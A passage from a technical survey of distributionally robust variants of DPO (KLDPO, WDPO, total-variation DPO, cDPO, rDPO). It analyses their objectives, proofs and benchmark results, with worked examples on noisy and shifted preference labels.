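$$m = \frac{1}{1 + 1/\tau}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

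That is 0.5 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.09 at $\tau = 0.1$. KLDPO therefore moves the model towards indifference on questions that divide the annotators. The corresponding formula for Dr. DPO has $1 - 1/\beta'$ in the denominator, so Dr. DPO doubled the margin at $\beta' = 2$.

### WDPO: a penalty on sensitivity

In the version of the Wasserstein ball behind WDPO, the adversary may shift each example $z_i$ by some amount $\delta_i$, provided that the average of $\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$ is at most $\rho^2$. For small shifts, the loss on an example changes by about $\nabla_z \ell_i \cdot \delta_i$. The adversary does most damage by moving each example in the direction of its gradient, and by moving examples with long gradients furthest. The worst-case loss is then approximately

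$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i \;+\; \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert \nabla_z \ell_i \rVert^2}.$$

If four pairs have gradients of length 1, 1, 1 and 3, the square root of the mean squared length is 1.73, and a radius of 0.1 adds 0.17 to the average loss. WDPO becomes DPO with a penalty on models whose loss changes sharply when the text changes slightly. Xu and colleagues take this approximation from an existing theorem, which applies when the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem does not cover a user population very different from the annotators.

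The implementation needs two further approximations. First, text consists of discrete word-pieces, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the text. WDPO instead uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent word-pieces inside the model. The distance between two prompts is then a distance between embeddings, and a shifted example may not correspond to any actual sentence. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists as a limitation of robust DPO that such a distance may not reflect what people consider similar. Second, the penalty leaves out changes to the label, because the label has no embedding. The theory lets the adversary turn "A is better" into "B is better", but the practical loss only considers small changes to the text around a fixed label.

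The other approximation removes the square root. With few examples on each processor, the average inside the root is noisy, so Xu and colleagues penalise each pair by $\rho\,\lVert\nabla_z \ell_i\rVert^2$ instead. They justify this as an upper bound, since $\sqrt{a} < a$ when $a > 1$. But if the mean squared gradient is below 1, the replacement is smaller than the original penalty. When the mean is 0.04, the original penalty is $0.2\rho$ and the replacement is $0.04\rho$.

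### The estimation guarantee

Xu and colleagues also ask how much data the robust methods need. Let $\hat\theta_n$ be the parameters that minimise the WDPO loss on $n$ pairs, and $\theta^\circ$ those that would minimise it with unlimited data from the same source. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\lVert \hat\theta_n - \theta^\circ \rVert^2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{8K^2 \log(2/\delta)}{\gamma^2\lambda^2 n}}.$$

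The constant $K$ bounds the loss, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ describe how strongly it curves. Taking the square root gives an error of order $n^{-1/4}$, and KLDPO has the same rate. Ordinary DPO has an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes four times as much data for DPO and sixteen times as much for the robust methods. The theorem bounds the distance to the ideal robust solution. How well that solution suits a new population depends on whether the ball contains that population's preferences.

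The proof assumes a log-linear model, in which

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top \psi(x, y)\big).$$

Here $\psi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features of the prompt and response, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$, whose size is bounded. A real language model also learns its features. Xu and colleagues say that the analysis extends to smooth neural networks, but the proof needs a loss that curves upwards in every direction, and neural network losses generally do not. A second assumption, which they acknowledge is moderately restrictive, is that the two responses in a pair differ in every feature direction, on average, under every distribution in the ball. This assumption also limits the ball's radius, because with a large enough radius a Wasserstein adversary could make the two responses in every pair identical, leaving no differences to learn from.

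The $n^{-1/4}$ rate comes from two steps in the proof. With bounded losses, the robust loss on $n$ pairs is within about $n^{-1/2}$ of its value with unlimited data. The loss rises at least as fast as the square of the distance from its minimum, so a gap of $n^{-1/2}$ in the loss allows a distance of $n^{-1/4}$ in the parameters. For DPO, the proof bounds the gradient directly and avoids this loss of precision. The paper leaves open whether a similar argument would work for the robust versions.

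The first step has a gap, because the proof establishes the bound for parameters fixed in advance and then applies it to parameters chosen using the data. A repair would normally keep the rate in $n$, up to logarithms, but add a dependence on the number of features $d$. The KLDPO bound also becomes very loose at low temperatures. It contains a factor of $\exp(L/\tau_{\min})$ under the square root, where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $\tau_{\min}$ is the smallest temperature the proof allows. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, so $L$ is at least that large. At the lowest temperature in the experiments, 0.005, the factor is therefore at least $10^{60}$, and the bound is too loose to be useful for those runs.

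Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, report a proof that closes the gap in rates. They improve the bound on the squared error for WDPO and KLDPO from order $\sqrt{d/n}$ to order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The error itself is then of order $n^{-1/2}$, as for DPO. Their analysis still assumes log-linear models and good data coverage, so it does not bring the theory much closer to real language models.

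They also apply the same kinds of ball to REBEL, an algorithm that replaces preference labels with scores from a reward model. At each step the current model $\pi_t$ writes two responses, and REBEL minimises

$$\left( \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] \right)^2.$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the reward model scores one response two points above the other, training adjusts the model until the first bracket, divided by $\eta$, is also 2. The logistic loss flattens at large margins, which is why the constant $\gamma$ in the WDPO bound can be tiny, whereas a squared error has the same curvature everywhere. The new method, DRO-REBEL, again adds a gradient penalty in its Wasserstein version and reweights examples in its KL version. Sahu and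 Wells report that it outperforms earlier robust and non-robust methods on two of the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used and on the HH dialogues. The method is still vulnerable to bad judgements, since they describe the reward model as a noisy substitute for the annotator's true scores.

### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues compared WDPO and KLDPO with ordinary DPO in three settings. In all three, they used reward models to supply the preference labels, which let them control how the preferences changed.

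The smallest experiment used GPT-2 and a dataset of short texts expressing emotions. The model continued each text from its first four tokens, and a classifier scored the completions for anger and fear. The training labels came from a mix of these scores, weighted 0.1 for anger and 0.9 for fear, and the evaluation gradually shifted the weight towards anger. DPO did best close to the training mix and deteriorated as anger gained weight, while both robust methods stayed fairly stable. Because the prompts stayed the same, this directly tests a change in preferences. The robust methods may have done better because they learned the old preference less strongly, as the smaller KLDPO margins would suggest, so the result does not show that they accounted for the new one.

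The second experiment used LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 criteria such as honesty and verbosity. Each training run weighted two criteria equally, for example truthfulness and complexity. The evaluation used four individual criteria and the overall ArmoRM score. In each run, at least three of these five measures were not used for the training labels. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five measures in all three runs. This is better evidence of generalisation than the emotion test, although ArmoRM produced both the training labels and the evaluation scores.

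For the third experiment, the researchers generated ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and paired the one with the highest overall ArmoRM score with the one with the lowest. They then tested the trained models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, BBH and MuSR test reasoning, MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA and MMLU-Pro test academic knowledge. The table gives scores in per cent, with the best IFEval setting where the paper reports several settings of a robust method:

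| Model | Method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | DPO, stopped early | 48 | 35 | 8 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| 1B | KLDPO, $\tau = 0.05$ | 56 | 36 | 8 | 26 | 32 | 18 |
| 1B | WDPO, $\rho = 0.01$ | 52 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
| 3B | DPO | 55 | 45 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B | KLDPO, $\tau = 0.005$ | 74 | 46 | 19 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| 3B | WDPO, $\rho = 0.005$ | 62 | 45 | 6 | 25 | 36 | 30 |
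| 8B | DPO | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 |
| 8B | KLDPO, $\tau = 0.01$ | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 |

KLDPO made large gains on IFEval at every model size and on MATH at the two larger sizes, but it lost eight points on MuSR at 8B. WDPO gained four and seven points on IFEval and was otherwise within two points of DPO. The researchers lacked the computing power to run WDPO at 8B because it computes two gradients at each step.

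These benchmarks do not measure a new population's preferences, since a maths problem has the same answer for everyone. The table also omits the original Instruct models. DPO scores 3 per cent on MATH at 8B but 8 per cent at 3B, which suggests that DPO training damaged the larger model's maths or its answer format. KLDPO may have avoided most of that damage without improving on the starting model. The paper gives no error bars and does not compare the new methods with any other robust method.

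### New preferences and mistakes

KLDPO and Dr. DPO treat the same batch in opposite ways. Suppose four pairs have DPO losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.4. At $\tau = 1$, KLDPO's weights are proportional to $e^{\ell}$, as Xu and colleagues derive. At $\beta' = 1$, the Dr. DPO loss of Wu, Xie and colleagues gives weights proportional to $e^{-\ell}$. The first four columns of figures show shares of the total weight in per cent:

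| Method | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 0.9 | Loss 2.4 | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| KLDPO | 7 | 10 | 15 | 67 | 1.82 |
| Dr. DPO | 43 | 32 | 21 | 5 | 0.55 |

DPO's factor $\sigma(-m)$ makes its correction for the hardest pair five times as large as for the easiest. KLDPO raises that ratio to 45, and Dr. DPO lowers it to about 0.56.

A loss of 2.4 means that the model gives the recorded label a probability of only 9 per cent. If the pair comes from the owner of a silk shirt who correctly prefers the dry cleaner, the extra weight is justified, since future users may own more silk. If an annotator clicked on the hot iron by accident, KLDPO puts two thirds of the batch's weight on training the model to give advice that would ruin the shirt. This is the main objection to worst-case weighting, and it applies to more than isolated mistakes.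 If a tenth of the labels are flipped and the model favours the better response in every pair by a margin of 2.3, the flipped pairs receive 53 per cent of the weight.

The objection is weaker if the flips are random and the model cannot tell flipped pairs from correct ones, because the majority of labels still determines which response the model prefers. With a tenth of the labels flipped, DPO's best margin is 2.2 and KLDPO's is 1.1, so KLDPO learns a weaker preference for the right answer. The danger is greater when a model can memorise individual pairs, because a mislabelled pair keeps its high weight until the model has learned the mistake. It is greater still when the errors follow a pattern. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists systematically wrong labels among the limitations of robust DPO.

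The published temperatures, between 0.005 and 0.1, can also make the weighting far more extreme than in this example. The LLaMA experiments used $\beta = 0.01$, which partly offsets this effect by keeping the losses close together. Two pairs whose log-ratio differences are 5 and −5 have margins of 0.05 and −0.05, and their losses differ by only 0.05. The harder pair has 1.6 times the weight of the other at $\tau = 0.1$, and about 22,000 times at $\tau = 0.005$.

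Xu and colleagues do not answer the objection directly. They recognise that tired or inexpert annotators produce noisy feedback, and they describe Dr. DPO as a method for corrupted data that does not address distribution shift. This separates the purposes of the two methods but leaves open what a developer should do with a dataset that has both problems. KLDPO gives the most weight to the most extreme loss. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe extreme losses as "more biased towards the baseline empirical DPO loss", which could be read as a reply to the objection. They apparently say this because the published formula subtracts the average loss inside the exponent, but that subtraction cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

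Their experiments do not settle the matter either, because none of them deliberately corrupted the labels. The leaderboard experiment was especially favourable to worst-case weighting because it paired the best of ten responses with the worst, so few pairs could have been nearly tied, and because the same reward model labelled every pair.

With human data, a developer could ask the original annotators to judge the highest-loss pairs again. An annotator who clicked the wrong answer by accident is unlikely to do so twice, while the owner of the silk shirt would probably choose the dry cleaner again. Removing the accidental clicks before applying KLDPO would reduce the conflict, but asking again would not catch errors caused by a mistaken belief about hot irons, because the annotator would repeat them.

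## Total-variation DPO: guarding against a shift in prompts

A model's users may ask about different things from those its annotators judged, as in the earlier example of cotton data and silk owners. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic, 2025) uses a total variation ball to build versions of DPO and of the older reward-model approach that are meant to be robust to this shift. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) still lists a mismatch between preference data and deployment prompts as a weakness of both approaches.

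### The objective and its batch weights

The robust DPO problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{D:\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}(D,\, D_{\text{src}}) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \sim D}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big],$$

where $D_{\text{src}}$ is the distribution that produced the training data. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of $n$ pairs and computes their DPO losses $\ell_i$. It then looks for the weights that solve

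$$\max_{q} \; \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i = 1, \quad q_i \ge 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big|q_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\big| \le \rho.$$

Finally, it updates the model with the weighted sum of the pairs' gradients.

Mandal and colleagues use a general-purpose solver to find the weights, but sorting the losses is enough. As in the earlier toy dataset, the adversary moves weight from the easiest pair to the hardest. Once the easiest pair has no weight left, the adversary takes from the next easiest, until it has moved $\rho$ in total. The batch of four pairs used earlier to compare KLDPO and Dr. DPO gives these shares of the weight, in per cent:

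| Method | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 0.9 | Loss 2.4 | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| Total variation, $\rho = 0.1$ | 15 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 1.22 |
| Total variation, $\rho = 0.4$ | 0 | 10 | 25 | 65 | 1.84 |
| Total variation, $\rho \ge 0.75$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.40 |
| KLDPO, $\tau = 1$ | 7 | 10 | 15 | 67 | 1.82 |

At $\rho = 0.4$ the hardest pair gets about as much weight as it does under KLDPO, but total variation weights depend only on the order of the losses. The hardest pair would still get 65 per cent of the weight if its loss were 0.91 or 24, whereas KLDPO would give it 32 per cent at 0.91 and nearly all the weight at 24. Using only the order limits the influence of one extreme pair, but it also gives the hardest pair its full extra weight when it is barely harder than the others.

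Wrongly labelled pairs tend to receive that bonus, just as they tend to receive more weight in KLDPO. If a tenth of the labels are flipped, 57 per cent of batches of eight contain at least one flipped pair. If the model already favours the better response in every pair, the hardest pair in each of those batches is a flipped one.

For a whole distribution, the worst case has a simple form, which Kuhn and colleagues derive and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves in another way:

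$$(1-\rho) \times (\text{average loss over the hardest } 1-\rho \text{ of the data}) \;+\; \rho \times (\text{largest loss}).$$

The second term gives the largest loss a weight of $\rho$ however rarely it occurs, which causes trouble for the theory below.

### Robust reward models and policies

Robust reward learning uses the same batch weights. The only change is that a separate reward model supplies the scores, so the loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$.

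The reinforcement-learning step that follows has a different objective. For each prompt, the value of a model $\pi$ is its average reward minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$v(x) = \bar r(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_x(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward over the model's responses to prompt $x$, and $\mathrm{KL}_x$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions of responses to that prompt.

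The adversary picks the nearby distribution of prompts with the lowest average value, and the model is trained to raise that average. The theory covers natural policy gradient, a method that scales each update by its effect on the model's output probabilities. The experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for this step, and multiply its estimate of each response's quality by the adversary's weights. Multiplying the policy loss by the weights instead worked slightly worse in early tests.

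A low value is an unreliable sign that a prompt needs more training. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so the data do not determine how high the scores for that prompt should be overall. Subtracting 5 from the score of every answer about cotton leaves all the preferences unchanged, but it could make the adversary target prompts about cotton first.

### A ball around whole examples

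Mandal and colleagues motivate robust DPO with shifts in the prompt distribution, but $D$ in their objective is a distribution over triples of a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The adversary can change any part of the triple, so the method works at the level of the dataset. Wu and colleagues describe its target as "data / prompt distribution shift", which covers both dataset shift and prompt shift.

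Taken literally, the ball lets the adversary move a share $\rho$ of the probability to new prompts, to responses that no model in the study would write, or to a reversed label such as "D over A". The batch algorithm can only reweight recorded pairs, but even so, its worst case may leave the mix of prompts unchanged.

Suppose a dataset has ten equally weighted pairs, five about cotton and five about silk. On cotton, the model has the right preference and four out of five annotators agree with it, so four pairs have a loss of 0.3 and one has a loss of 1.3. On silk, the model mildly prefers the wrong response, and all five pairs have a loss of 0.9. The average loss is 0.5 for cotton and 0.9 for silk, so a developer worried about new prompts would want more weight on silk. With $\rho = 0.1$, the adversary moves a tenth of the total weight from a cotton pair with a loss of 0.3 to the one with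 a loss of 1.3. The average rises from 0.70 to 0.80, but silk's share stays at 50 per cent. An adversary restricted to changing the mix of prompts would raise silk's share to 60 per cent, for an average of 0.74.

This extra freedom, intended to protect against new questions, can also weaken the preferences the model learns on familiar ones. If the data contained only the comparison of laundry answers A and B, with 73 per cent of annotators preferring A, there would be no prompt mix to shift, but the total variation adversary could still change the split to 63 and 37 per cent at $\rho = 0.1$. The best margin would then fall from 1 to 0.53. At any radius of 0.23 or more it would be zero, making the model indifferent between the two answers.

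A ball on prompts alone needs the expected loss for each prompt, averaged over the responses and labels that the prompt would normally receive:

$$\max_{Q_X} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_X}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell \mid x\big]\Big].$$

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) studies this kind of problem for general prediction tasks. Its adversary picks any subpopulation above a minimum size rather than a distribution in a total variation ball, but the same distinction applies. The paper shows that letting the adversary choose inputs and labels together gives a larger worst-case loss than letting it choose inputs alone, unless the input fully determines the label. Letting it choose both can also make training focus on examples whose observed loss is high because of random noise.

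With several labelled pairs per prompt, the problem is easy to fix by averaging the losses within each prompt and computing the adversary's weights from those averages. With one pair per prompt, a high loss could mean a hard prompt or an unlucky label, and one cannot tell which from the data. For this case, Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses, which lets their method use information from neighbouring examples. Applying it to language models requires a sensible measure of distance between prompts. Their main error bound also shrinks very slowly when inputs have many dimensions, as text embeddings do, although the method did better in their high-dimensional experiments than the bound would suggest. Jian and Yang's method also needs a distance between prompts, because it perturbs prompt embeddings.

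The robust policy step avoids the problem because its value $v(x)$ is already an average over responses to one prompt, and the model can generate as many responses as needed to estimate it. Of the three robust methods in the paper, only this one has an adversary that is formally limited to shifting the prompts.

Some researchers would not mind that the other two include the labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that uncertainty about preferences should be the main reason to make DPO robust, because more data is unlikely to remove it, whereas iterative training keeps supplying new prompts and responses. But this argument favours a set that covers only the labels, since an adversary with a single budget for everything may use it on the prompts or responses instead.

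### The guarantee and its cost

For the log-linear models described earlier, Mandal and colleagues state that robust DPO comes within order $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case loss, on average over the random batches, if the number of steps $T$ and the batch size $n$ satisfy

$$T = O\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big), \qquad \frac{n}{\log n} \;\ge\; O\Big(\frac{\beta^2 (2B+J)^2(1+2\rho)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

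Here $B$ limits the size of the parameters, and $J$ is the largest log-ratio between the reference model's probabilities for the two responses in a pair. The guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over all the steps. Ignoring logarithms, training uses about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples in total, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many samples, with four times as many steps and batches four times as large. The robust policy step uses a total of the same order, but with far fewer steps and much larger batches.

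The batches have to grow because a small one rarely contains the hardest examples, so its worst case is too mild on average. More steps do not correct this. If $M$ is the largest possible loss, the proof puts the underestimate at no more than

$$3M(1+2\rho)\sqrt{\frac{4 + \log n}{n}}.$$

At $\rho = 0.1$, a batch needs about 18,000 pairs to bring the bound below a tenth of $M$. The DPO experiments put eight pairs on each of up to eight processors. Even with all 64 pairs in one batch, the bound exceeds $M$, so it is uninformative.

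The bound is also wrong as stated. Suppose one pair in 100 million has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. At $\rho = 0.2$ the true worst-case loss is 0.2, because a total variation adversary can move a fifth of the weight to that pair. A batch of a million pairs contains it about one time in a hundred, so the batch's worst-case loss averages 0.002. That is 0.198 too low, but the formula allows an underestimate of at most 0.018. The mistake comes from a step that treats the root-mean-square of the adversary's weights as no larger than their mean, when it is actually no smaller.

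The proof adapts an argument from *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020). That argument covers sets, such as chi-squared divergence balls, that limit how much weight an adversary can give to a very rare example. A total variation ball has no such limit, so the $1/\varepsilon^4$ result needs a further assumption, for example that losses near the maximum are reasonably common.

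Wu and colleagues compare the $1/\varepsilon^4$ total with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ for their offline listwise method. Their adversary changes the ranking within each example, so a small batch does not underestimate the worst case. The two methods address different problems, so the lower sample count does not make the listwise method a more efficient way to guard against a shift in prompts.

### Results on new benchmarks

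Mandal and colleagues trained two open models, gemma-2b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. They tested them on other Unified-Feedback pairs and on two benchmarks that stood in for new conditions, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The DPO results, in per cent, were:

| Method | Gemma: Unified-Feedback | Gemma: HHH | Gemma: MT-Bench | Mistral: Unified-Feedback | Mistral: HHH | Mistral: MT-Bench |
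|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| Robust, $\rho = 0.1$ | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| Robust, $\rho = 0.4$ | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| Robust, $\rho = 0.8$ | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| Robust, $\rho = 1.0$ | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Robust DPO usually did better than DPO, especially with Mistral. But for Gemma on HHH-Alignment, it was slightly worse at radii up to 0.4 and nearly five points worse at 1.0.

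The gains on Unified-Feedback are harder to explain as robustness. Protection against a shift should reduce performance when there is no shift, yet Gemma gained 3.6 points on the training distribution at $\rho = 1.0$, where training uses only the hardest pair in each batch. Emphasising difficult pairs may instead have helped the model learn more in its single pass through the data. The benchmarks change the responses and judges as well as the prompts, so they cannot isolate the effect of a prompt shift.

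The reward models benefited less. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in four categories, the ordinary Gemma reward model averaged 72.3 per cent over five runs and the best robust one, at $\rho = 0.2$, averaged 72.9, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5. At $\rho = 0.4$ the average dropped to 61.0. For Mistral, the ordinary reward model scored 79.3 and no robust version matched it. Some Gemma reward models trained without the Anthropic HH portion of Unified-Feedback did better than the ordinary one on HHH-Alignment, but all of them did worse on MT-Bench.

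The PPO runs used only 5,000 training examples, and most Gemma results were within about a point of those from ordinary PPO. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 31.3 to 57.8 per cent at $\rho = 0.1$, but a baseline that low suggests the ordinary run had gone wrong.

The paper highlights a rise in Gemma's reasoning score on RewardBench from 45.9 to 55.9 per cent with robust PPO at $\rho = 0.1$. All of the gain came from one mathematics subset, where the score rose from 14.1 to 38.3 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Scores fell on all six programming subsets. The gain was also measured in a single run, and results varied widely between runs in these experiments. One robust Gemma reward model at $\rho = 1.0$ scored 73.4 per cent on RewardBench, while the five-run average at that radius was 46.4.

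## cDPO, rDPO and worst-case labels: errors within a single pair

cDPO, rDPO and the worst-case pair loss keep the prompt and both responses fixed and allow only the label to be wrong, whereas the adversary in total-variation DPO can change prompts, responses and labels within one budget.

### What random flips do to a preference

An annotator who prefers blotting a wine stain to ironing it can still click the wrong button. A common model of such errors gives every label the same probability $\eta$ of coming out reversed, whatever the pair is about. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, worked out what DPO learns from data of this kind. If a share $p$ of annotators truly prefer the first response, the share of recorded labels that favour it is

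$$\tilde p = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = p + 2\eta\left(\tfrac12 - p\right).$$

With enough labels and a flexible enough model, DPO reproduces the recorded share. The learned probability is therefore closer to 1/2 than the true probability, by $2\eta$ times the true probability's distance from 1/2. At $\eta = 0.2$, DPO learns a true probability of 0.9 as 0.74.

Flipped labels shrink the margins of strong preferences the most. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the best margin between laundry answers A and B falls from 1 to 0.57, and the one between A and D falls from 4 to 1.32. In this idealised case, the order of the answers stays the same as long as the flip rate $\eta$ is below 1/2.

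Real datasets normally hold only one label per pair, so a large model can memorise a flipped label and learn the reverse of the true preference for that prompt.

### One identity, three losses

Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$. Reversing the label changes the sign of the margin, and

$$\ell(-m) = \log(1+e^{m}) = \log\big(e^{m}(1+e^{-m})\big) = \ell(m) + m.$$

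So the loss under the opposite label is the loss under the recorded label plus the margin $m$. Any weighted sum of the two losses, with weights that add up to 1, is the DPO loss plus a multiple of $m$.

**cDPO**, or conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, gives the recorded label a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite label a weight of $\varepsilon$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m.$$

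This is label smoothing, a standard technique against overconfident classifiers.

**rDPO**, or robust DPO, comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. It subtracts the loss on the opposite label and rescales the result:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

**The worst-case pair loss** lets an adversary choose the flip probability $q$, up to a limit $\rho$:

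$$\max_{0\le q\le\rho}\big[(1-q)\,\ell(m) + q\,\ell(-m)\big] = \ell(m) + \rho\,\max(m, 0).$$

When the margin is positive, flipping the label raises the loss, so the adversary uses its whole allowance. When the margin is negative, it leaves the label unchanged. The adversary's possible choices form the total variation ball around a single recorded label, and Jian and Yang use the same kind of worst case for the label component of TPO.

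With $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ both at 0.2, the losses are:

| Loss | Added to the DPO loss | At $m = 1$ | At $m = -1$ | Best margin for one recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | nothing | 0.313 | 1.313 | no limit |
| cDPO | $\varepsilon m$ | 0.513 | 1.113 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | $-\varepsilon m/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | −0.020 | 1.647 | no limit |
| Worst case | $\rho\max(m,0)$ | 0.513 | 1.313 | 1.39 |

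cDPO and the worst-case loss agree when the model agrees with the label. When the model disagrees, cDPO forgives part of the loss, since the label may be wrong, but the worst-case loss forgives nothing. rDPO lowers the loss on agreement and raises it on disagreement.

### Finite targets and unlimited ones

The slopes of these losses explain the last column. DPO's slope is $-\sigma(-m)$, which is always negative. cDPO adds $\varepsilon$ to the slope, and the total is zero when $\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon$, which gives a target margin of

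$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

cDPO's target margin is 2.20 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 1.39 at 0.2 and 0.41 at 0.4. Training lowers any margin above the target. With $\rho$ in place of $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss has the same slope for positive margins and therefore the same target, which is zero when the radius $\rho$ is 1/2 or more. rDPO subtracts $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ from a slope that is already negative, so its loss falls without limit as the margin grows. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the magnitude of its slope is always at least one third.

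It seems perverse to answer doubts about the labels by pushing harder on every label. The justification is the average over correct and flipped labels. Suppose that A is the right answer in a group of comparisons with D, that the model already prefers A by a margin of 4, and that a fifth of the labels are flipped. DPO pushes the margin up with strength 0.018 on each correct label and down with strength 0.982 on each flipped one, for an average push of 0.182 downwards. rDPO adds a third to both strengths. Its average is

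$$0.8 \times 0.351 - 0.2 \times 1.315 = 0.018$$

upwards, which is exactly what DPO would do if all the labels were correct.

The methods therefore behave differently when a comparison has many labels. With a true preference of 0.9, a fifth of the labels flipped and the parameter of each robust method set to 0.2, the learned probabilities are 0.74 for DPO, 0.64 for cDPO, 0.90 for rDPO and 0.59 for the worst-case loss applied to each label separately. Only rDPO recovers the true preference. The flips already move the model towards indifference, and cDPO and the worst-case loss move it further.

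When each pair has one label and the model can memorise it, the advantage shifts from rDPO to cDPO and the worst-case loss. On a flipped pair, these two stop at a margin of 1.39, while rDPO keeps pushing the model towards the wrong answer. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO's updates on flipped pairs are more aggressive in the wrong direction than DPO's. They rely on the correctly labelled majority to outweigh these updates, which requires the model to generalise across pairs.

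### The price of an unbiased loss

Chowdhury and colleagues prefer rDPO because it is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ equals the DPO loss on the correct label. The table confirms this for a margin of 1. The rDPO loss is −0.020 on the four labels in five that are correct and 1.647 on the one that is flipped, which averages to 0.313, the DPO loss on the correct label.

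They reject cDPO for lacking this property. They also reject a more direct loss, the negative log-probability of the recorded label under the flip model:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The objection is weaker against this loss. Its average value differs from that of the DPO loss, but with the right $\varepsilon$ it has the same best margin and so also recovers the true preference of 0.9. It also responds less to the flipped label "D over A". At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a margin of −4, the correction has a strength of 0.05, compared with 0.98 for DPO and 1.32 for rDPO. The loss's drawback is that a badly wrong model also learns slowly from correct labels.

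The unbiased correction has a cost in variance. At a margin of $m$, random flips give the rDPO loss a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon}\,|m|.$$

For a margin of 1, the standard deviation of the rDPO loss is 0.67 at a flip rate of 0.2, 2.4 at 0.4 and 25 at 0.49, while the mean it estimates stays at 0.313. At a flip rate of 1/2 the formula divides by zero, and no other formula would work either, because a label that is wrong half the time carries no information.

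The same factor appears in the main theorem. For a log-linear model with $d$ features and $n$ pairs, the estimation error is of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out constants that depend on $\beta$ and on the range of the scores. Matching the accuracy of DPO on clean data therefore takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs: about 2.8 times at a flip rate of 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 2,500 times at 0.49. To turn this into a bound on the reward the model earns, the theory also needs the starting model's responses to cover every feature direction. The theorem also covers neural networks, but there the bound keeps a term that does not shrink with more data.

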